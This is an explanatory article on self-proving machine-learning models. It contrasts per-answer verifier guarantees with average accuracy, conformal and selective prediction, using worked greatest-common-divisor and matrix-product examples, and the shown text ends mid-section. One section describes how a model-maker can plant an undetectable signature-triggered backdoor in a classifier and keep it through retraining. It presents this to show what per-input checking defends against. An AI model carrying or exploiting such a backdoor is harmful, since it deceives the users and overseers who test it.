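# Self-proving models: a guarantee for each answer compared with accuracy on average

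## What is a self-proving model?

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that answers a question and then proves to a fixed checking program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. The verifier reads the question and the answer, may ask the model further questions, and then accepts or rejects. For any question and any model, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most a small value that its designers have worked out beforehand. This guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas an accuracy score is an average over many questions and doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct.

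The term comes from *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), which opens with a student, Bob, who gets stuck on a question while revising for an algebra exam. He asks a large language model, which answers 42, and he has to decide whether to believe it. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score describes the benchmark's questions as a group, and his question may be easier, harder or unlike any of them. He can ask the model to explain its answer, but language models can argue fluently for wrong answers and badly for right ones. A proof that a simple program can check would help him much more, because he could rely on the check even though he cannot do the algebra.

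### The parties and the protocol

The setting needs a task with definite right answers. The input x is the question, the output y is what the model returns, and the ground truth F is the function that gives the correct answer, F(x). People who train ordinary models often know F only through examples. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), an MIT lecture by a co-author of the founding paper, treats F as a function that may be very hard to compute and that the trainer may not be able to write down. Whoever builds a verifier has to know more about F, because the verifier is a program for one particular F and somebody must have stated formally what counts as correct.

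The prover tries to convince the verifier that an output y is correct for an input x. Here the model is the prover, so it produces y and then uses an interactive proof to try to convince the verifier. The verifier starts with x and y and sends the model a query, and the model replies. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and each reply can depend on everything exchanged so far. The verifier then accepts or rejects. The transcript consists of the output followed by the queries and replies in order. If a protocol needs only one message from the prover and no randomness in the verifier, that message is called a certificate.

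The verifier sees only the model's replies, so the protocol works the same way for a transformer, a pocket calculator or a person typing. The verifier is also handwritten. Amit and colleagues describe it as a simple and efficient algorithm that runs in a trustworthy environment, and they call it the anchor of trust.

### Accuracy, completeness, soundness and verifiability

Accuracy is the familiar quantity. Let μ be a distribution over inputs, for example the mix of questions from which a benchmark takes its sample. A model M has accuracy at least α with respect to μ if

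Pr[ M(x) = F(x) ] ≥ α, where x is a random draw from μ.

Amit and colleagues call this "correctness", though "accuracy" is the more common word. The probability is over both the random choice of question and any randomness the model uses to generate its output.

Two conditions define a good verifier V. Completeness means that correct answers are provable: there is some honest prover H such that, for every input x,

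Pr[ V accepts (x, F(x)) after questioning H ] = 1.

Soundness means that incorrect answers are not. For every prover P, every input x and every output y other than F(x),

Pr[ V accepts (x, y) after questioning P ] ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error. The bound holds for every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. In protocols that use randomness, the bound depends on the prover not knowing the verifier's random choices before the verifier makes them. People estimate accuracy from a sample of test questions, but they prove the bound s by analysing how the verifier works.

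The last definition concerns the trained model again. Its verifiability, with respect to V and μ, is at least β if

Pr[ V accepts (x, M(x)) after questioning M ] ≥ β, where x is a random draw from μ.

Amit and colleagues call such a model β-self-proving.

| Guarantee | Whose property it is | What it ranges over | Where the chance comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (α) | the model's | an average over inputs from μ | the draw of the input; the model's sampling |
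| Verifiability (β) | the model's, with a given verifier | an average over inputs from μ | the draw of the input; the model's sampling; the verifier's random choices |
| Completeness | the verifier's | every input with its correct output, for one honest prover | the verifier's random choices |
| Soundness (s) | the verifier's | every input, every incorrect output, every prover | the random choices of verifier and prover |

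Soundness comes from the verifier, so training the model can raise β but cannot change s. If a company replaces a good model with a careless one, or with one that somebody has tampered with, and keeps the same verifier, β may fall from 0.9 to 0.1, but s stays the same. Changing the questions can also lower β, because β is an average over the input distribution μ. A model that proves nine answers in ten on the kind of input it trained on may prove almost none on another kind. The verifier still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, because the soundness guarantee does not depend on μ.

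The guarantee on the model's side is only an average because nobody can expect more from a learned prover. Completeness means that one honest prover succeeds on every input. Amit and colleagues point out that classical proof systems offer no guarantee for a prover that is nearly honest but occasionally makes a mistake, and a trained network is at best a prover of this sort. It will sometimes give the wrong output and sometimes the wrong proof, and β measures how often it gets both right.

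A model with verifiability β and soundness error s has accuracy at least β − s. The verifier cannot accept correct outputs more often than the model produces them, so the probability of accepting a correct output is at most the accuracy. The probability of accepting an incorrect output is at most s. Therefore β is at most the accuracy plus s. With β = 0.90 and s = 0.01, for example, the model must be right on at least 89% of inputs from μ. Accuracy does not imply verifiability, because a model could answer every question correctly but fail to prove any answer, giving it accuracy 1 and verifiability 0.

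A tester needs questions with known answers to estimate accuracy, but doesn't need the answers to estimate β, because the definition of β depends on F only through the verifier. The tester runs the model and the verifier on each question and counts how often the verifier accepts.

The definitions above assume that each input has a single correct output. Amit and colleagues also give a looser version for tasks where several outputs are correct or a near miss is good enough. Their example is counting the primes up to some x below a billion. They measure the error as the distance from the true count divided by a billion, and fix a tolerance λ. If a user can accept a count that is off by 1,000, then λ is one in a million. Completeness then applies to exactly correct outputs, and soundness to outputs whose error exceeds λ. The verifier may accept or reject an output that is wrong but within the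 tolerance.

### Why the verifier has to be cheap

A useless verifier can satisfy either completeness or soundness alone. A program that rejects everything is perfectly sound, with s = 0, but not complete, while one that accepts everything is perfectly complete but not sound. A program that ignores the prover, computes F(x) itself and compares the result with the model's answer meets both requirements, but anyone able to run it would not need the model.

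The definition requires a verifier that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but it puts no limit on provers. Amit and colleagues say that polynomial time is just the customary measure and that one could count memory or circuit depth instead. They regard it as crucial that the verifier be more efficient than the honest prover. The same condition is central to the neighbouring field of verifiable computation, in which a weak computer hands a job to a strong and untrusted one. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) state in *State of the Art Report*, a survey from Aarhus University, that checking should take much less effort than computing.

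In verifiable computation, the client specifies a program, and the proof shows that the output is what that program returns. A self-proving model, by contrast, has no prescribed program. It may reach its answer by a textbook method, by something like pattern matching or by luck. The method doesn't affect verification, because the proof concerns the answer.

### The greatest common divisor, worked in full

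Amit and colleagues tried the idea on a task small enough to follow by hand: finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both without remainder. For the input 212 and 159, the ground truth is 53 (212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53), and the model has to output 53 and prove that it is the greatest common divisor.

The proof consists of two integers, the Bézout coefficients, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Étienne Bézout. For inputs a and b and a claimed divisor y, the model sends integers m and n, and the verifier accepts if both of these hold:

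1. m × a + n × b = y.
2. y divides a, and y divides b.

Given 212 and 159, the model outputs 53 as their greatest common divisor, along with the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier computes 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 and gets 53, then checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Both checks pass, so it accepts. The proof is a certificate because the model sends only one message and the verifier uses no randomness and sends no queries.

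If y is positive, these two tests guarantee that it equals g, the true greatest common divisor of a and b. By condition 2, y is a common divisor of a and b, so y ≤ g. By condition 1, y = m × a + n × b. Since g divides both a and b, it also divides y, and because y is positive, y ≥ g. Therefore y = g. The rule as the paper writes it omits the requirement that y be positive.

If the model answers 51, whether by mistake or dishonestly, condition 2 fails. Dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 159 by 51 leaves a remainder of 6. Condition 2 doesn't use the coefficients, so the verifier rejects 51 whatever pair the model sends.

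Suppose instead that the model claims 1. Condition 2 holds, since 1 divides every integer, but the model must also find integers m and n with m × 212 + n × 159 = 1. Since 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53, the left-hand side equals 53 × (4m + 3n), which is a multiple of 53 and so cannot equal 1. No such m and n exist, so no model could find them, however much computation it used.

A false claim can also pass condition 1. The claim 106 passes it with coefficients 2 and −2, because 424 − 318 = 106, but fails condition 2, because 106 does not divide 159. For this input, the positive numbers that some pair of coefficients can produce are the multiples of 53, and the positive numbers that divide both inputs are 1 and 53. Only 53 meets both conditions, so no positive false claim has a proof that the verifier would accept, and the soundness error is s = 0. Protocols in which the verifier makes random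 queries usually have a small positive s.

The verifier must also check that the coefficients are integers. Otherwise, a prover could send the fractions 1/212 and 0, which give the value 1, and pass both tests.

Completeness also holds, because suitable coefficients exist for any two positive whole numbers and the extended Euclidean algorithm finds them. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The last nonzero remainder is the greatest common divisor. The extended version records how to write each remainder as a combination of the two original numbers. For 212 and 159, the first division gives 212 = 1 × 159 + 53, which rearranges to the proof, 53 = 1 × 212 − 1 × 159. The second division leaves no remainder, so 53 is the greatest common divisor. The coefficients 4 and −5 also work (848 − 795 = 53),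 and a model that sends those has proved its answer too.

On this input the verifier saves no work. It does two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder, while Euclid's method needs only two divisions. The verifier saves work when Euclid's method takes longer. For 46 and 39, another of the paper's examples, the method takes five divisions and ends at 1. The coefficients are −11 and 13, and the verifier checks that −506 + 507 = 1. For 6,765 and 4,181 the method takes eighteen divisions. As the inputs get larger, the number of divisions in Euclid's method grows slowly, while the verifier always does the same five operations, though on larger numbers. The saving is modest on such an easy problem. Nobody needs a neural network to compute a greatest common divisor, but it is a good example because every step is visible.

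The same example shows how a model's accuracy can be higher than its verifiability. If the model outputs 53 and sends the coefficients 1 and 1, its answer is right, but the verifier computes 371 and rejects. One of the paper's trained networks gave the right divisor for 98.8% of pairs but proved it for 60.3%.

Amit and colleagues give the example of Alice, a user who needs the value of a function on one input and faces high stakes if it is wrong. She can estimate the model's average accuracy from a set of questions with known answers, but she can't know from that whether a particular output is correct. With a verifier, she can run the protocol on that output. If the output is wrong, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − s, and Alice can then ask the model again or look for a better one.

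### Where the idea comes from

Programs that return evidence with each result are much older than machine learning. The extended Euclidean algorithm is one example. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn lists it among the forerunners of his field, along with al-Khwarizmi's work on multiplication and later work on programs that check themselves. A standard reference for the latter is *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989). Mehlhorn does not claim to have invented the concept, but he does claim that he and Stefan Näher were the first, in 1995, to make it the design principle of a large software library, LEDA, which contains data structures and algorithms. The name "certifying algorithm" dates from 2003.

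*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness w. A separate checker accepts the three together exactly when w proves that y is correct for x. The paper's introductory example is again the greatest common divisor with its two coefficients, but witnesses need not be arithmetic. For example, a certifying program can test whether a network is connected. If the answer is yes, it returns a spanning tree, a set of links that joins all the points without forming a loop. If the answer is no, it returns a group of points that no link connects to the rest. Both witnesses are quick to check. Checkers can also be far simpler than the programs they check. In LEDA, the description and code for maximum matching in a graph, one of the harder problems, fill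 15 pages, while the checker fits on one.

In the terms used above, a correct checker of this kind is a verifier with s = 0 and a single message from the prover. Alkassar and colleagues add that the user need not care how the output and witness were produced, and users of a self-proving model need to take the same attitude. The older field has no reason to define β, because certifying programs are designed to return a valid witness every time, and any failure to do so is a bug. A neural network has no such design and normally fails on some share of inputs.

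The other ancestor of self-proving models is the interactive proof. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) proposed a kind of proof in which, unlike with a written proof, the recipient asks questions and has a very small chance of being convinced of something false. Accepting that chance of error makes it possible to prove a much wider range of claims than written proofs seem able to. By 1990, theorists had shown that any claim a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory has an efficient interactive verifier. Paradise tells his students that this class covers any problem they could dream of solving.

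That theorem guarantees that an honest prover exists, but this prover may need computing power that no one has, so the theorem should be applied to models with caution. For narrower classes of problems, there are protocols whose honest prover also runs in polynomial time. Results in complexity theory do not establish whether a network can learn to act as the honest prover.

The May 2024 preprint combined these two lines of work with machine learning. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum wrote it, and Goldwasser is one of the inventors of interactive proofs. It was published the following year in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025), with the same four authors and the same main claims.

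Models that produce formal proofs existed before the preprint. AlphaGeometry proved olympiad geometry problems, and several groups had trained networks to write proofs for Lean, Coq and Metamath, which are computer systems that check mathematical proofs line by line. Amit and colleagues regard all of these as self-proving models for particular proof systems. They contributed a general definition, which lets researchers discuss the verifier's soundness and the model's verifiability without specifying a subject, and worked out how to train such models.

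In one method, Transcript Learning, the model learns to reproduce transcripts that the verifier accepted. In the other, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model generates its own answers and proofs, and trainers adjust it towards those that the verifier accepts.

Using a verifier in training has since become common, but it does not by itself give users anything to check. A developer can release the trained model without the verifier, leaving users to rely on its average accuracy. Surveying the field in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) distinguish prover-verifier games, which have mostly served to shape models during training, from self-proving models, where a verifier checks each answer at the time of use.

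## What does average accuracy say about one particular answer?

A model that answers 1,000 test questions without a mistake probably has a low error rate. If its true error rate on the input distribution μ is b, and the tester draws each question independently from μ, the model gets all 1,000 right with probability (1 − b)^1000. At b = 0.3%, that probability is just under 5%. So either the true error rate is below about 0.3%, or the tester drew a lucky set of questions, which would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 0.3% an upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence.

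The same reasoning works when the model makes some mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, take the general rule from earlier work by Gascuel and Caraux. If the model makes k errors on m questions, and the tester tolerates a probability δ of drawing a misleading test set, the bound is the value of b that solves

Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

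The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors when the true error rate is b. Two errors in 1,000 questions, a score of 99.8%, give a bound of about 0.63% at 95% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that no tighter numerical bound exists in this setting, so a tester who wants a tighter one needs more questions. If there are no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so getting it below 0.01% takes about 30,000 questions.

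Average accuracy helps a company that expects a million questions from μ plan for the mistakes. It also helps a single user if the question is in effect a random draw from μ and the user knows nothing else relevant to it. In that case, the answer is wrong with probability b. Bob's algebra question may not be such a draw.

### What the score leaves open

Suppose a model's accuracy is known to be exactly 99.8%. On a million questions drawn from μ, it will give about 2,000 wrong answers, and nothing distinguishes them from the roughly 998,000 correct ones.

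The errors may also be spread unevenly. If e(x) is the probability that the model gets input x wrong, the overall error rate is the average of e(x) over μ. An average of 0.2% could mean that e(x) is 0.2% on every input, or that it is 100% on one input in 500 and zero on the rest. In the second case, asking again doesn't help a user with one of the bad inputs, because the model gets it wrong every time.

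The average does limit e(x) for common inputs. If x makes up a share p of all questions, e(x) can be at most 0.2% divided by p. For a question that makes up 1% of the traffic, the model can fail at most 20% of the time. For a question that makes up a millionth of the traffic, the limit is far above 100%, so the average doesn't constrain e(x). A test of 1,000 questions also has only about one chance in a thousand of including that question. Most questions people want help with are rare in this sense.

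The score also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on a different mix of questions. If 1% of the test questions are hard, and the model gets a fifth of those wrong and everything else right, its error rate is 0.2%. A specialist who asks hard questions half the time will see an error rate of 10% from the same model.

### Confidence scores and abstention

One way to say more about a single answer is to attach a confidence to it. A model's confidence is calibrated if nine in ten of the answers to which it attaches 90% are correct, and likewise for every other value. Calibration therefore describes accuracy over all inputs from μ that receive the same confidence, and that group can be very broad. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches 90% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but Bob learns nothing from its confidence that he didn't already know from the benchmark. Calibrated confidence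 that varies with the difficulty of the question is more useful, but even among answers given 99%, one in a hundred is wrong, and Bob can't tell which.

Selective prediction uses the confidence to decide whether to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv add a threshold to a trained classifier and a confidence function. The classifier answers when the confidence is above the threshold and outputs "don't know" when it is below. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The user chooses a target risk and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then uses binary search on a labelled sample to find a threshold, applying the bound from the start of this section at each step. It divides δ by the number of steps because each extra test on the same data is another chance for the bound to fail.

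On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was 93.5% accurate. With a target risk of 1% and δ = 0.1%, the selective version answered 78.6% of the held-out images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

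The confidence function doesn't have to be a true probability, since the method uses it only to rank inputs. But it has to rank them reasonably well, because the method accepts wrong answers that have high confidence. The held-out half of the CIFAR-10 data had about 5,000 images, so the classifier accepted roughly 36 wrong answers. The guarantee covers two random draws, first the labelled sample and then the new input from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with soundness, which does not average over tasks.

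### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, produces a set of candidate answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. It works with any model and needs no assumption about how inputs and answers are related.

The common version, split conformal prediction, takes a trained model and a separate calibration set of questions with known answers. A score measures how badly each known answer fits the model's prediction. If the model predicts a number, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the truth. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 95%, the method uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold. For a new question, it returns every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

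This works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The exact requirement is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the questions would not change their joint probability. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general result that, for a target of 1 − α and n old questions, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

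Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that this probability is taken over everything random, including the calibration data, the new question and its answer. An example from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, shows what that means for an individual. A doctor gives each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. Barber and colleagues observe that this would not reassure a young patient, because the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for the others. If the under-25s are 4% of the clinic's patients, ranges that are right for 99% of everyone else are enough to reach 95% overall.

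### The impossibility of a guarantee for the exact input

The young patient would prefer conditional coverage, a 95% chance that the range is right for patients with exactly those characteristics. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues' version of the result is that any method with this guarantee must return ranges of infinite average length at almost every input, except single inputs that have positive probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the result to answers of any type. If no single input has positive probability, then for every input, each candidate answer, right or wrong, must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. On a multiple-choice question with five options and a target of 95%, the set must therefore contain at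 least 4.75 options on average. A method that ignores the question, lists all five options 95% of the time and returns nothing otherwise gives the same coverage with the same average set size.

The reason is easiest to see with a rare question. Let x₀ be a question that comes up once in a billion, and let the calibration set hold 1,000 questions. The chance that x₀ is among them is about one in a million. Now imagine a second world that is the same as ours except that the correct answer to x₀ is y₀, where y₀ can be anything. The calibration data differ between the two worlds only if they contain x₀, so the method almost always behaves the same way in both. To meet its 95% guarantee for x₀ in the second world, the method must include y₀ at least 95% of the time. It must then include y₀ at least 95% of the time in our world too, to within about one in a million. Since y₀ was arbitrary, the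 same is true of every possible answer.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee is achievable, for example 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to get it is to run the ordinary method at 99.5% instead of 95%. The failure rate in a group with a tenth of the patients is then at most ten times the overall rate of 0.5%, which is 5%. The resulting ranges are very wide, but the researchers proved that no method does essentially better if the guarantee has to cover all possible groups of that size. A narrower guarantee, covering only groups of similar patients under some fixed measure of similarity, is achievable, though it becomes harder to achieve as the family of groups becomes more complex.

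Some assumptions can also provide the stronger guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if the answer is a linear function of the inputs plus bell-shaped noise of constant size, the textbook prediction interval has exactly 95% coverage at every input. They describe this as a special feature of that model, so anyone who relies on it is also relying on the model's assumptions.

The theorem doesn't contradict a verifier's soundness guarantee, because it is about methods that get their information about the ground truth from examples, and examples cannot settle a question that isn't among them. The greatest-common-divisor verifier needs no examples because its author built in a rule about divisors that holds for all pairs of numbers. Per-input guarantees are therefore possible where someone can state and prove such a rule, and the theorem shows why more test data can't replace the rule.

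### Conformal guarantees for language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models in two main ways, and recent tests show how much the averaging matters there.

The first approach is to sample several answers and return a set that probably contains a correct one. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They sampled five answers per problem from the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a second trained model score them. With a single threshold and a target of 95%, the returned sets contained a correct answer for 95.1% of problems overall, but for only about 80% in the hardest of five difficulty groups. The sets contained 4.73 of the five samples on average, so users would receive nearly every answer.

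The paper's own method lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt, here an estimate of its difficulty. This raised coverage in the hardest group to 88.5%, still below 95%, and cut the average set to 2.35 answers. The guarantee is conditional on the chosen features, not on the exact question, and the user still has to pick the right answer out of the set.

The second way is to filter an answer claim by claim. The system splits a response into separate factual claims, scores each one, and deletes those that fail a calibrated threshold. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over questions, every remaining claim is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on biographies, competition mathematics and search-engine questions, with reference texts supplied to the models. At high factuality targets, the filter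 often left responses that were empty or had nothing useful in them. An empty response counts as fully factual, just as a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

They also tested what happens when exchangeability fails. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the responses came from a different model, the share of fully factual responses could fall below the target, and on the mathematics problems it fell far below. They also replaced up to 50% of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply as the rate rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back up to the target, but many more responses then came out empty. Adding too few left factuality well short of the target, and in practice nobody knows the right number in advance. The truth labels came from a small language model, so the exact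 figures deserve some caution, although the team compared its labels with human ones. The direction of the result matches the theory, since the guarantee never covered data from another source.

### Errors that testing cannot find

Errors can also be deliberate, when a model's maker wants it to fail on chosen inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-out customer records and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company can sell this service to applicants.

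The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and everyone else can check the signatures but not forge them. The dishonest company adds a hidden check to a clean classifier. If certain digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest, the classifier gives the output the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the clean one. To find even one input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure, even with a billion tests. Someone who has seen several doctored applications still can't produce a new one.

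This version is undetectable only to people who can query the classifier but not read its code. The second construction removes that restriction for a particular training method, Random Fourier Features, and a similar one covers certain simple neural networks. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell a tampered model from a clean one, even given the finished model, the training data and the random numbers, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. These results show that such backdoors are possible in classifiers, and in the second case only in simple ones. They are not evidence that anyone has put one into a large language model. But they mean that an accuracy score, however large the test, doesn't rule out that the model is wrong exactly where its maker wants it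 to be.

A per-input check catches these errors because it tests each answer instead of trying to decide whether the model is clean. Suppose the maker of a greatest-common-divisor model tampers with it so that it returns a wrong divisor whenever the inputs carry a hidden signature. The verifier rejects that divisor like any other wrong one, and the maker's secret key doesn't help get it accepted. At most, the maker can make the model fail to prove its answers on the chosen inputs, which the user will notice. The bank cannot use this check, however, because it has no formal rule for which loans it should approve.

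The other remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss are weaker or narrower. Further training on honest data may not help, because they show that the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can remove the effect of small manipulations, but only if the user knows how large they are, and a maker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. A company could also prove that it carried out the training correctly, but someone would still have to check that the random numbers were generated honestly, and this approach suits customers buying computing power better than those buying expertise.

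### Proving that a model is accurate on average

Interactive proofs can also be about a whole model. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, whose aim *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes as proving that a learned model is probably approximately correct (PAC) with respect to a given distribution and class of models. A customer with little computing power can then check a model learned by a party with more.

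In a protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier draws a set of labelled examples and sends them to the prover. The prover returns a model from the agreed class and claims that it does nearly as well on those examples as any model in the class could. The two then check that claim using a general protocol for proving that a computation is correct. If the check succeeds, the verifier accepts the model. The verifier draws enough examples that, with high probability, a model that is nearly the best on them is also nearly the best on the whole distribution.

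The customer now has a proof, but it only covers the model's average accuracy. If the best model in the class is wrong on 10% of inputs, the proven model may be wrong on slightly more than 10%. Even if the proven model is wrong on only 0.2%, the customer gets about 2,000 wrong answers in a million and can't tell which they are. Amit and colleagues identify this as the difference between PAC verification and their self-proving models. A model with a backdoor could even pass such a proof without cheating, if it belonged to the agreed class, because the doctored inputs are too rare in the distribution to affect the average much.

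### When average accuracy is enough

For some functions, average accuracy can be turned into correctness on every input. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the method, called self-correction, around 1990. The simplest case is a linear function, where F(x + r) = F(x) + F(r).

Suppose a program f is meant to compute F(x) = 7x on the numbers 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101 as hours wrap around at 12. It is correct except at x = 20, where it always returns 0 instead of 39. Its error rate is 1 in 101, but a user who asks for f(20) will get the wrong answer every time. The user can instead pick a random number r from 0 to 100 and subtract f(r) from f(20 + r). With r = 50, f(70) = 86 and f(50) = 47, and the difference is 39, which is correct. This method fails only when r = 20, which makes f(r) wrong, or r = 0, which makes f(20 + r) wrong.

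In general, if r is uniformly random, then so is x + r, whatever x is. If the program errs on a fraction ε of all inputs, each of the two calls is wrong with probability at most ε, so the difference f(x + r) − f(r) is wrong with probability at most 2ε. To reduce this error, the user repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer. In the example, one attempt fails with probability 2/101, and a majority of five attempts fails less than once in ten thousand times.

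Here a test score does limit the chance of error on each input. If a program makes no errors on 1,000 uniformly random inputs, the tester can put ε below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Each attempt is then wrong with probability at most 0.6%, and a majority of five is wrong at most about twice in a million. This holds for every x, including inputs on which the program itself always fails. The remaining 5% is the chance that the test set was misleading. It also doesn't matter if the program's maker chose which inputs it fails on, because the program only has to work on random numbers, not on the user's own x.

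The method requires test inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole domain, so a score on a benchmark's mix of questions isn't enough. The program must also give the same answer to a query regardless of what came before. And the function must have an algebraic structure that lets a user compute the answer at x from the answers at random inputs. Similar methods exist for polynomials of low degree. Bob's exam questions lack this structure, since he can't add a random question to his own and subtract its answer afterwards.

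## How sure can the user be of an accepted answer?

If the verifier for greatest common divisors accepts a positive answer, that answer is correct, because the verifier's soundness error s is zero. Many other verifiers save work by checking at random, and their s is small but positive. These verifiers can accept a wrong answer, so the user needs to know how likely an accepted answer is to be correct.

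### Freivalds' test

One of the simplest randomised checks is a test for matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply matrices A and B, one takes each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the bottom right entry of the product is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

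Suppose a model claims that the product is a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier checks the claim in four steps:

1. It tosses a coin for each column of C and writes down a 0 or a 1 each time. The results form a vector r.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts if steps 2 and 3 gave the same vector, and rejects if they did not.

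If the coins give r = (1, 1), then B times r is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and A times that is (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). C times r is (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects. It also rejects with r = (0, 1), which gives (22, 50) and (22, 51). But it accepts with r = (1, 0), which gives (19, 43) on both sides, and with r = (0, 0), which gives zeros on both sides. The four vectors are equally likely, so the verifier misses the error in one test with probability 1/2.

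A correct product passes with every r. A wrong one fails at least half the time, whatever the error. To see why, let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row j and column k. The verifier accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. The j-th entry is d × r_k plus a sum that doesn't involve r_k. Whatever the other coins showed, changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes this entry by d, so it cannot be zero in both cases. At least one of the two values of r_k therefore exposes the error. Zhang and colleagues give this argument for matrices of any size. Some errors are easier to catch. If the model also wrote 20 in place of 19, the product would pass only with r = (0, 0), and the probability of accepting it would fall to 1/4.

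The verifier never computes the product of A and B. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while one test takes at most three million and 20 tests take at most 60 million. The saving is smaller for smaller matrices. With 20 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues count 15,600 additions and multiplications for the full product and 11,700 for five tests. For the 2 × 2 example, the test takes more work than computing the product.

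Repeating the test makes s smaller. The verifier draws a new r each time and accepts only if every test passes. A wrong product passes 20 independent tests with probability at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. For 40 tests, the bound is 2^−40, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

Repeating the check works because the verifier tosses fresh coins each time, and the model cannot predict them. If the model could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. Repeating a check that has no randomness achieves nothing. For example, a faulty program that passes a fixed set of software tests once will normally pass them again.

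The one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong product comes only from the verifier's random choices. A, B and C stay fixed, so the bound holds for any matrices, including ones no one has multiplied before and ones a dishonest model-maker chose because the model gets them wrong. If a model without a verifier is wrong on only one input in a million, a user who has that input still gets a wrong answer. With the verifier, that user would see a rejection in all but about one run in a million.

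Extra tests don't make a correct product fail, because the model sends only C. They can, however, if the model must reply in every round. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of Freivalds' test in which the model must supply the three vectors from steps 2 and 3 itself, and one inadequate reply leads to rejection. If the model has a 99% chance of replying properly in each round, a correct answer passes 5 rounds 95% of the time, 20 rounds 82% and 40 rounds 67%. Adding rounds to lower s can therefore also lower the verifiability β.

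### The chance that an accepted answer is wrong

The soundness error s limits the probability that the verifier accepts an answer if the answer is wrong. A user with an accepted answer wants to know the reverse, the probability that the answer is wrong if the verifier accepted it. The two probabilities can be very different.

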